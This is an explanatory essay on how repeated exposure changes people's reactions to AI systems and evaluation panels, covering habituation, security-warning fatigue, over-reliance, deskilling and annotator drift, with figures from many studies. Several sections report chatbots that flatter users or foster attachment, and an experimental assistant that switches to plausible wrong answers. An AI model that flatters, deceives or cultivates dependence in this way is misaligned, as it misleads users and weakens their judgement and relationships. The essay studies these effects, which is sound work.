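Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, list ten characteristics of habituation, some of which researchers use as tests for it. A habituated response recovers at least partly if the stimulus is withheld for a while. The response also strengthens when the stimulus changes, and an unrelated strong stimulus can revive the response to the original one. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* applies the last test to fruit flies, which jump at certain odours. The researchers repeated an odour until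 the flies stopped jumping, then shook some of them for 75 seconds. If the odours had come at least a minute apart, the shaken flies responded more strongly to the next one than flies that had only rested, so exhaustion could not explain why they had stopped jumping. With shorter gaps, shaking gave no such advantage, which suggested fatigue.

| Why the reaction weakened | After a rest | When the cue looks different but means the same |
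|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Partly returns | Returns |
| Fatigue | Returns | Stays weak |
| Learning that the cue is harmless | May partly return | Stays weak, if people recognise the meaning |
| Lost novelty | Mostly stays weak | Returns only if the whole product feels new |

A rest therefore cannot distinguish habituation from fatigue. It does not cleanly distinguish habituation from extinction either, because extinguished responses also partly return after a pause, as Pavlov found. Changing the cue is more informative than a rest.

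With repetition, responses to weak stimuli fade faster than responses to strong ones, so mildly unpleasant replies should stop bothering a panel sooner than shocking ones. Responses also tend to fade faster each time the repetitions resume after a break, and some of the decline can last for weeks, so a month between cycles may not be enough to restore a panel's first reactions.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

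The largest experiment on how people's reactions to a chatbot change with repeated use comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, a language model anyone can download, sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the model warm and jokey, with claims of feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings, and a preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that participants noticed the difference and that the model's writing lost little coherence.

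The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation with the model. They talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one setting of the model, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was on scales from 0 to 100. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions about a month later.

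In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps between the first and last conversations, this gives

$$19 \times 0.17 \approx 3.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 19 \times 0.19 \approx 3.6$$

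so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the colder models. Helpfulness showed no such pattern. The two kinds of model differed by only 0.2 points on average, and the comparison stayed steady all month.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster with the warm models, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also increasingly felt that the model did not understand them. After four weeks, people who had used the warm models scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this a month later, and daily conversations with warm models had no measurable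 benefit for emotional or social health.

The GPT-4o episode did not show whether users would have tired of flattery or grown attached to it in a longer test. In this trial, both happened. The comparison is reasonably close, since increasing the strength of the steering vector also made Llama considerably more sycophantic in automated tests. Kirk and colleagues describe the result as a separation between liking and wanting, and they classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will develop this pattern.

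The researchers call the fall in engagement habituation, but they did not test whether engagement recovered after a break or after a change in the model's manner. Still, fatigue with the study is a poor explanation, because it should have lowered ratings of the cold models too. People might have started giving middling answers after filling in the same scales twenty times. That would bring the two groups' engagement ratings closer together, but the gap in separation distress widened over the same month. Dropout is an unlikely cause, since 91% of those who started talking with the model stayed until the final day and dropout rates did not differ between settings.

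Comparisons between the daily users and the single-session group are weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The odds that a participant chose to say goodbye to the model at the end were twice as high after a month as after one session.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a developer worries that a chatbot could hold people's attention by acting like a friend, and adopts a rule that rejects any model whose engagement rating is more than 10 points above that of a reserved comparison model. The trial's warm models would fail at session one, with an advantage of 11 points, and pass at session twenty, with an advantage of 4, even though nobody had changed them. If the gap shrinks steadily, by about 0.36 points per session, the verdict changes at around the fourth session.

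The first verdict is close, and another sample of people could easily have produced 9 points instead of 11. The later pass is comfortable but would mislead the developer. The warm models lost only about 3 points of appeal, and the rest of the improvement came from the comparison model. New customers would still feel the full attraction in their first conversation. Most importantly, the developer adopted the rule to prevent unhealthy attachment, and attachment had grown while the engagement gap shrank.

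Testing only new participants would keep the verdict from changing with experience, but a developer can learn very little about attachment from one conversation. To find out whether people are becoming attached, the developer has to let them use the model for weeks, measure their separation distress directly, and set a separate limit for it.

### Tools that people rate higher with practice

Users may rate a product more highly once its novelty has worn off. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) reports a three-week study of 12 people using AI tools for science communication. Participants spent an average of 4.3 sessions finding out what the tools could do and which features they wanted. After this familiarisation phase, they rated the tools as more useful, mainly because they had learnt to customise the prompts. A developer who stopped testing after the first session would have underestimated the tools'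 value.

The change can also reverse direction within a few sessions. *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure et al., 2026) studied 12 usability evaluators, who watch recordings of people using a product and note where they have difficulty. In each of five sessions over three weeks, every evaluator analysed one video alone and one with each of two AI assistants. One assistant, instructed to act as a novice, found 54% of the known problems, and the other, instructed to act as an experienced evaluator, found 76%. The evaluators did not know that the assistants differed by design.

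Evaluators' trust in the two assistants and ratings of their efficiency were high in the first session, dropped in the second, and recovered from the third onward. One evaluator explained that she was impressed at first, became critical when she noticed mistakes, and then learnt what to expect. Evaluators ignored 8% of suggestions in the first session and 16% in the second. A developer who ran one cycle after each session would have seen a decline followed by a recovery, even though the assistants had not changed.

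The first session also failed to reveal a real difference in quality. Evaluators initially rated the two assistants almost equally for expertise, and rated the weaker one lower only from the second session. Over the whole study, they ignored 20% of the weaker assistant's suggestions and 6% of the stronger one's. This change in ratings reflects learning, which made the evaluators' judgements more accurate.

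In the early sessions, some evaluators watched a video twice, often to check their notes, but by the fourth session nobody did. This saved time, but the evaluators may have been growing either more skilled or more willing to accept AI advice unchecked.

Two studies with 12 people each cannot establish how long novelty lasts. Kuang and colleagues also point out that their sessions lasted about 90 minutes, compared with 20 in the science communication study, so four of their sessions would give participants much more practice than four of the shorter ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that one-time evaluations are not enough because people adapt to AI tools and find new uses for them. That seems right, but a developer still has to find out how long adaptation takes for its own product by continuing a pilot study until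 the ratings level off.

### Security warnings that people stop heeding

It may be harmless if people like a chatbot less over time, but people who stop reacting to a warning lose its protection. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on how people get used to warnings. Unlike the chatbot trial, these experiments included both a rest and a changed stimulus.

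In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner once a day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 computer security warnings, four times each, and rated how serious they were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied, with an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow. The researchers mixed in ordinary software screens, some repeated and some new, to distinguish a weaker response to repeated images from general tiredness.

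As the warnings recurred, activity fell in brain regions that process images, and participants' eyes came to rest on new spots less often. The number of these fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or about 0.75 over a day's four viewings, then rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half the loss. Fixations per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, close to the drop of about 1.5 that these rates imply. The brain scans also indicated recovery between days, except before the last day. Attention to the varied warnings fell more slowly but did not recover any better overnight.

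The scanner experiment measured attention, so Vance and colleagues followed it with a field experiment on behaviour. For three working weeks, students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw about five messages a day, roughly a third of which contained a forbidden request.

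At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those who saw changing designs refused 76%. Each further message reduced the odds of refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the varied one, and these reductions accumulated over about 70 messages. After a break of at least a day, the odds of refusal were about twice as high as without one, but the evidence is weak because this result was significant only in a one-sided test. The figures cover 102 students and exclude 32 others who did not continue beyond the first week.

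The fixed warning stopped almost nine in ten risky installations on its first day but little more than half three weeks later. A gate that tested it only on the first day would have missed this decline. Warnings inside chatbots may lose their effect faster or more slowly, depending on how often they appear and how much is at stake, so chatbot developers would need to test them over a similar period.

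### When fading alarm is correct

People may stop reacting because they have learnt that nothing bad happens. Ignoring harmless things is useful, and Brock Kirwan, one of the researchers behind the warning experiments, accepts that habituation is not necessarily bad, according to a summary by Fox School of Business (2017). In the field experiment, no student was harmed by a risky app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have come to see the warnings as false alarms. Similarly, if a safety panel flags fewer replies in each cycle, its early flags may have been false alarms and its latest figure may be the most accurate.

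This objection explains at most part of the field result. Both groups of students had the same harmless experience, and the only planned difference between them was how the warning looked, yet one group ended 21 points below the other. Learning could account for the 11-point fall among students who saw varied designs, although they may also have habituated somewhat. In a survey at the end, students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the innocuous ones. These ratings suggest that students had not decided the forbidden permissions were safe, though they may have been repeating what the quiz had taught them.

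Experience can also teach the wrong lesson when harm is rare. Suppose one risky app in a hundred does real damage. A student who installed 26 of them, about as many as each participant came across, would have a good chance of noticing nothing:

$$0.99^{26} \approx 0.77$$

Members of a safety panel are in a worse position because they never suffer the harm they are judging. After repeatedly reading dangerous medical advice without becoming ill, they may correctly learn that the replies are harmless to them, but this doesn't show whether the replies are safe for patients.

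A developer can tell correct learning from habituation by showing the panel a mix of replies that specialists have classed as harmful or harmless. If the panel has learnt correctly, it will stop flagging the harmless replies and continue to flag the harmful ones, much as the usability evaluators came to ignore the weaker assistant more than the stronger one. If it flags fewer of both, it has not learnt correctly, whatever the cause of the decline.

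Another test is to change the appearance and the danger separately. When the same danger appears in new wording, a habituated panel should react again, while a panel that has judged the danger to be small should not. When a new danger appears in the old format, people who are still reading will notice it. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which participants saw the same dialogue box many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

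A third option is to attach a small consequence to ignoring a genuine warning, such as losing part of a bonus. If participants keep ignoring warnings when doing so loses them money, the reason cannot be that they have learnt that warnings have no consequences.

Users of the friendly chatbot may likewise have habituated to its warmth, or they may have correctly judged that it was no more helpful than the cold one. Giving some of them a month's break or a new, equally warm persona would have helped to show which.

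## Over-reliance and weakened independent judgement

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement or a check would have been better. Accepting a wrong answer is not always over-reliance. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system about drug interactions and knows that it errs once in ten thousand answers. She may reasonably accept a routine answer without looking it up, though she will occasionally be wrong. But if a mistake could kill a patient and looking up the answer takes ten seconds, skipping the check is over-reliance even when the answer is right. Trust is justified when it fits how often the system is right, how much harm a mistake would do and how easy it is to check. One common source of over-reliance is automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over other evidence, including one's own observations.

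Between two cycles, the pharmacist may start checking less without trusting the system more, perhaps only because she is busy. She may trust it more but still check every answer because her employer requires it. Or she may forget drug interactions through lack of practice, which is called deskilling, and miss an error even when she reads the answer carefully. Each change needs its own measure: logs of what people look up for checking, questionnaires for trust, and a test without the system for skill. The remedies also differ, because a reminder to check may help someone who has stopped checking but not someone who no longer recognises an error.

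None of these changes is automatically harmful. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that anyone assessing repeated use should name the bad outcome they are looking for, because good advice changes people too. For over-reliance, the obvious bad outcome is that people miss errors they would once have caught.

### How a run of correct answers leads to missed errors

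Suppose that a share $e$ of a system's answers contain an error, that a user checks a share $c$ of the answers, and that a check reveals an existing error with probability $d$. If the user picks the answers to check at random, the share of all answers that contain an error she misses is

$$M = e\,(1 - c\,d)$$

If 5% of a system's answers contain errors, and a participant checks 80% of the answers with a 90% chance of catching an error in each check, she misses errors in 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.4% of answers. After some weeks of mostly correct answers, she checks only 40%, and the share with missed errors rises to 3.2%. Even if the developer reduces the error rate to 3%, she misses errors in 1.9% of answers, more than at the start. A more accurate system can therefore leave users with more undetected errors. Deskilling has a similar effect, but it lowers the chance that a check succeeds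 ($d$) instead of the share of answers checked ($c$).

Checking declines because it takes time and usually finds nothing. If a check costs $k$ and an undetected error costs $L$, the check is worthwhile when

$$\hat e\,d\,L > k$$

where $\hat e$ is the user's own estimate of the error rate. Each correct answer lowers that estimate, and at some point checking no longer seems worth the trouble. This is sensible reasoning, but the evidence behind it is often thinner than it feels. After $n$ correct answers in a row, the data are still compatible with an error rate of up to

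$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% level. For 20 correct answers, that is 14%. And only the answers she has checked should count. If she checked five of the 20, the limit is 45%, because the other fifteen may have contained errors that she never noticed. The less she checks, the fewer errors she finds and the more reliable the system seems, so the decline can sustain itself.

Panel members do not suffer from the errors they miss, so $L$ is close to zero for them, and they may stop checking sooner than real users would.

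### Three rounds of questions about videos

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether people checked an AI assistant's answers against the source videos. The 917 participants answered nine questions in three rounds, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible, and each answer appeared in one of three videos. A control group had only the videos, while two other groups could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. In one of these two groups, the assistant switched without warning to plausible but wrong answers in the third round. The website logged what people played, so the researchers knew whether someone had watched the passage containing the answer.

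Over the three rounds, 10% fewer participants relied only on watching the relevant passage when the videos were under a minute long, and 6% fewer when they were longer. The share who only asked the assistant rose by 15% for the shorter videos and 17% for the longer ones. While the assistant was right, asking only the assistant was reasonable. Participants with AI who skipped the passage were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than those who watched it, compared with 30 to 37 points without AI. People with AI also finished faster.

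When the assistant began giving wrong answers, accuracy fell to about 20% on questions for which people had not watched the passage. These questions made up 45% of answers in the short-video group and 60% in the long-video group. Participants who had watched the passage were only 9 points less accurate than the control group for short videos and 5 points less accurate for long ones. Confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so a developer would not have detected the problem by asking participants how sure they were. Some people did become suspicious. For short videos, the share who asked the assistant and then watched the passage was 15.7% with the deceiving assistant and 7.9% with the helpful one. For long videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%.

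A gate that ended after the second round would have recorded accurate answers and growing speed, with only the viewing logs giving an early sign of danger. The experiment cannot show how much the two rounds with a helpful assistant contributed to the later errors, because nobody encountered the deceiving assistant in the first round. Møller and colleagues attribute the errors to trust formed while the assistant was helpful. That is plausible, but people paid to finish a twenty-minute task might have accepted wrong answers from the start. A fourth group with a deceiving assistant in every round would have distinguished between the two explanations.

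### What people can do when the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked on a series of problems with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, available in a sidebar. The other group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

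| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Across the three experiments, the evidence for worse unaided performance is therefore firmer than the evidence for giving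 up sooner.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, and the AI can hardly have caused that. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups' scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly.

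The participants used a chatbot for ten to fifteen minutes, which is probably too short a time for adults to forget fractions. They had missed some practice, and Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers had also changed their sense of how long a problem should take. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect may have worn off within hours, or it may accumulate with daily use.

Even a temporary effect can distort an uplift study in which the same people work first with AI and then without it. If participants solve 90% of a set of problems with AI, the uplift ratio is 90/77 = 1.17 against the control group's 77% in the second experiment, but 90/71 = 1.27 against the 71% that people achieved after losing the AI. The second ratio is higher because using the AI first lowered the baseline score, even though the system is no more powerful.

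Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct verdict, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed six items that the chatbot misclassified, so participants had little reason to distrust it. Accuracy rose by 21 points on average during the discussions, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session.

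The judgements participants made at the start of each session are a cleaner test of whether this decline reflects deskilling, because participants who had lost the skill should have done worse there too. Accuracy at the start fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness or short-term dependence after each conversation may explain at least part of the steeper decline, and that people seemed to recover somewhat between sessions. The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, and 38 of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks. It is therefore weak evidence that AI caused a lasting loss of skill.

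Participants' accuracy at the end of the sessions fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fabricated items but barely changed on real ones. They seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, not just more willing to call everything real, which should have raised their accuracy on real items. The added errors were also the dangerous kind, in which a fabricated item is accepted as real. A safety panel that changed in this way would let more harmful replies through without clearing any more of the harmless ones.

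Budzyń and colleagues looked for deskilling among practising doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). At several centres, doctors working without AI found growths in the bowel less often after AI had become routine there than before. The doctors were experienced and their patients were real, so the result is more relevant to medical safety than a fractions test. But the study was observational, and Liu and colleagues count it among the correlational evidence. If doctors began to use AI for some patients and not others, for example, the patients they examined without it may no longer have resembled those examined before AI was introduced. To measure a skilling effect in Wang and Baiocchi's sense, the researchers would have needed to compare these doctors with similar ones who had never used AI, over the same period.

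### Studies in which people did not rely more

Familiarity can also make people more cautious. WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* summarises a study that surveyed more than 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or tell it about themselves, particularly in personal matters. Their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

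The description matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate and to disclose information among the project's main subjects. The six surveys ran from September 2024 to July 2025, according to *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports that 1,007 people answered the first survey and 434 the last. Participants answered questions about their favourite AI system, but they could change favourites, and companies were updating the systems throughout. The decline could therefore reflect differences in the systems, changes in the people, or which people stayed in the panel.

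The dates of the rounds may matter as well, because a panel that becomes warier of AI between them may simply be following public opinion. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), surveys before and after the boom showed growing demand for human control over decisions such as medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

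Stated willingness also doesn't show how people behave when a system is wrong. Someone may delegate fewer tasks and still accept every answer on those that remain. Dependence can also grow while attitudes weaken. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people's average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 over more than a year, while both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI weakened. A developer who asked only about attitudes might have concluded that people were losing interest. A single question about trust can mislead too, because people may come to trust AI more in one respect and less in another. Participants in a small three-wave study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), came to see AI as more reliable even as their average rating of its data safety dropped from 5.9 to 4.9.

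Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour directly in *Tailored to you*. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. Some chatbots used personal details from a questionnaire, some used summaries of earlier conversations, and some used neither. After the last session, participants had to use AI to help them propose new uses for a household item. They believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ideas, but some of the AI's suggestions were impossible.

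The two groups with personalised chatbots accepted, on average, 0.12 and 0.17 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. Neither difference was significant, and the standard errors make a true difference much larger than half a suggestion unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that personalisation did not cause much over-reliance on the task. It does not show that five days of use had no effect, because everyone took the test only once, at the end. In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session, and people reported being more willing to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues could have tested whether this growing confidence made people accept more bad suggestions by giving the same test to new participants on the fifth day.

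### When the check is another person

People cannot look up the right answer to a personal dilemma, but they can ask a friend for a second opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how a sycophantic chatbot affects whether people do so. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot.

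Participants usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so repeated use mostly maintained it rather than increasing it. Participants' sense of being understood grew from session to session, and grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot, even though none of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but did not spend significantly less time with others.

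In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked with a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem with someone close to them. This suggests one way flattery could reduce checking, though the researchers did not count how many second opinions people sought. A further 500 people tried all three chatbot styles in one sitting, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it had understood them best. A gate based on user preference would have favoured the chatbot that made a second opinion seem less necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer the same choice after three weeks of use, but participants' growing sense of being understood gives little reason to expect that they would have turned against the sycophantic chatbot.

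### Why the same panel can make a system look better or worse

Suppose a developer shows a panel 400 answers from a medical chatbot, of which 380 are correct and 20 contain errors the developer planted. The panel has to flag every answer that seems wrong. In the first cycle, it catches 14 of the planted errors and also flags 38 correct answers. The chatbot and the planted errors stay the same, but by the third cycle the panel's members have come to trust the chatbot. They catch 10 planted errors and flag only 4 correct answers.

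| Measure | Cycle one | Cycle three | The unchanged chatbot appears |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Planted errors missed | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | Worse |
| Complaints about planted errors | 14 | 10 | Better |
| All complaints | 52 | 14 | Better |
| Correct verdicts by the panel | 356 of 400 (89%) | 386 of 400 (96.5%) | Better |

A gate that limits missed errors might now reject the chatbot, while one that limits complaints would pass it more easily. Overall accuracy is especially misleading because it rises only when correct answers are common enough. Here they outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the panel gains far more by accepting correct answers than it loses by missing wrong ones. In Møller and colleagues' third round, where almost all the deceiving assistant's answers were wrong, the same readiness to accept answers greatly reduced accuracy.

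The missed errors are the most relevant figure if real users will have to catch mistakes themselves, and 50% is the better estimate if those users become equally trusting.

Twenty planted errors are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the panel missed four errors it had caught in an earlier round and caught no new ones, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.125, so chance could explain the change. The developer would need more planted errors, or separate results from many panel members.

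With enough of them, planted errors can help to correct the complaint count. Suppose the panel also reviews a batch of ordinary answers in each cycle and finds 28 genuine errors in the first and 20 in the third. Dividing by the share of planted errors caught each time gives

$$\frac{28}{0.7} = 40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20}{0.5} = 40$$

so the chatbot made about as many errors as before, and the apparent improvement came from the panel. The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones and returning participants have not learnt to recognise them.

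To find out why the panel misses more errors, the developer can look at how often its members opened the medical sources. If they did so less often than before, they have probably begun to check less. If they did so just as often, the developer can tell them that a particular answer is wrong and ask them to find the mistake. If members could do this in the first cycle but no longer can, they have lost some of the skill, and reminding them to be careful will not bring it back.

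## Fatigue and shifting standards among evaluators

Even if a panel member is as skilled as before and trusts the system no more, she may give different verdicts in a later cycle because she is tired or has changed her mind about what should be flagged.

Evaluator fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy caused by sustained judging and reversible with rest. It builds up over minutes or hours, so a month between two cycles should remove it. Fatigue can distort a single cycle, but it explains a trend across cycles only if the sessions have also changed. For example, if each evaluator judges 100 replies in the first cycle and 200 in the third, half of the third cycle's judgments are made after the evaluator has already read 100 replies that day. The longer session alone may explain a fall in accuracy. Moving the sessions from morning to evening could have a similar effect.

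Other changes remain after a night's sleep and carry over into the next round. People get better at the task with practice, grow bored with the project, or settle on new standards.

### Tiredness within a session

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined how individual workers' accuracy changed within a single session of labelling images. It used CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average, but 18 of them (0.7%) were less accurate on their last 100 photographs than on their first 100 by more than 10 percentage points. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder pictures do not explain the declines.

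Some of the 18 appear to have tired or lost interest. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around the hundredth photograph and recovered some 20 photographs later. This looks more like a lapse of attention, since fatigue should not lift while the work continues. The sessions included ten attention checks, very easy items meant to catch people who are not looking, but nine of the 18 passed them.

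These figures suggest that serious decline within a session is rare in easy work. They do not show whether the average worker got slightly worse, because they include only workers whose performance fell sharply. Reading 200 long or upsetting chatbot replies is also much harder than sorting 200 pictures.

Hospital studies come closer to testing fatigue in demanding work. Mou and colleagues cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each draft with the final version reviewed by a senior colleague. Drafts generally resembled the final versions less as the working day went on. The resemblance increased for a while around lunchtime, though by less towards the end of the week. Recovery after a break is consistent with fatigue, although resemblance to a final report is only a rough measure of accuracy. In a study that is harder to interpret, 197 radiologists reading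 mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The late-morning readers may have been too tired to tell healthy from diseased tissue, or they may have become more cautious and reported anything doubtful. Distinguishing these explanations would also require the share of cancers found.

### Change from one batch to the next

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded a much larger decline over several weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled about 3,500 tweets in seven batches of 500 as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling. The steepest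 drop was between the fourth and fifth batches. Agreement for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is conventionally rated excellent and doesn't show the decline. An earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets reported a similar fall but did not investigate the cause.

Abdulmumin and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall in agreement. Agreement was about as high on longer tweets, and on tweets whose language was hard to identify, as on the others. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. Their runs of identical labels also grew, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. That is possible, but a random order of labels in the dataset's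 overall proportions would already give runs of about 1.6, and a student who had begun to call more tweets neutral would produce longer runs even while reading every tweet carefully.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, agreement was 0.98; when more than a day separated their labels, it was 0.65. Coursework had spread the later batches over longer periods, so the average gap grew from under a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Because the gaps grew along with the students' experience, the data cannot show which of the two mattered. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. This pattern would be expected if each student had gradually settled on a different boundary, so a developer cannot assume that falling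 agreement means a panel has become careless.

Evaluators can also disagree because the material is hard to tell apart. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by recent AI models. They kept a steady pace, but their agreement was 0.07, close to chance. An earlier study with the same rating scheme had found agreement of about 0.72 on stories that differed more in quality. Fatigue may have contributed to the low agreement, but it is more likely that the newer stories were too similar in quality. As successive versions of a product become more alike, evaluators comparing them may disagree more even if they are as careful as before.

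Researchers can check whether an evaluator has changed by showing them the same item twice without saying so. Agreement between evaluators does not show this. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used such hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, for which two of them judged 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same verdict on 61 of the 80 repeats and the other on 67. Few of the changed verdicts were to or from "annoying", and they showed no clear direction.

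The annotators may nevertheless have drifted between sessions. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, though the rate was flat within each batch. Hidden repeats could not have revealed this jump, because both showings of an item fell within one batch. The first annotator's rate stayed at about 11.5% in both batches but rose to 17.9% in a later set, and this annotator reported having become more alert to the phrase. Habituation would have lowered the rate. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were only two annotators, both expected recent papers to annoy them more, and the second annotator's upward trend was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Still, repeats within a session are a poor test for drift between cycles. Detecting that drift calls for anchor items, which are identical items that return in several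 cycles.

Practice can outweigh fatigue. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had annotators check whether computer-written text was supported by its source. After each round, a project lead from the annotators' team audited a sample of their verdicts. For summaries of news articles, the share that passed the audit rose from 67% in the first round to 87%, then 94%, then 100% in each of the last four rounds. Annotators also became faster, taking 308 seconds per summary near the start and 264 at the end. The researchers attribute both changes to growing familiarity with the guidelines.

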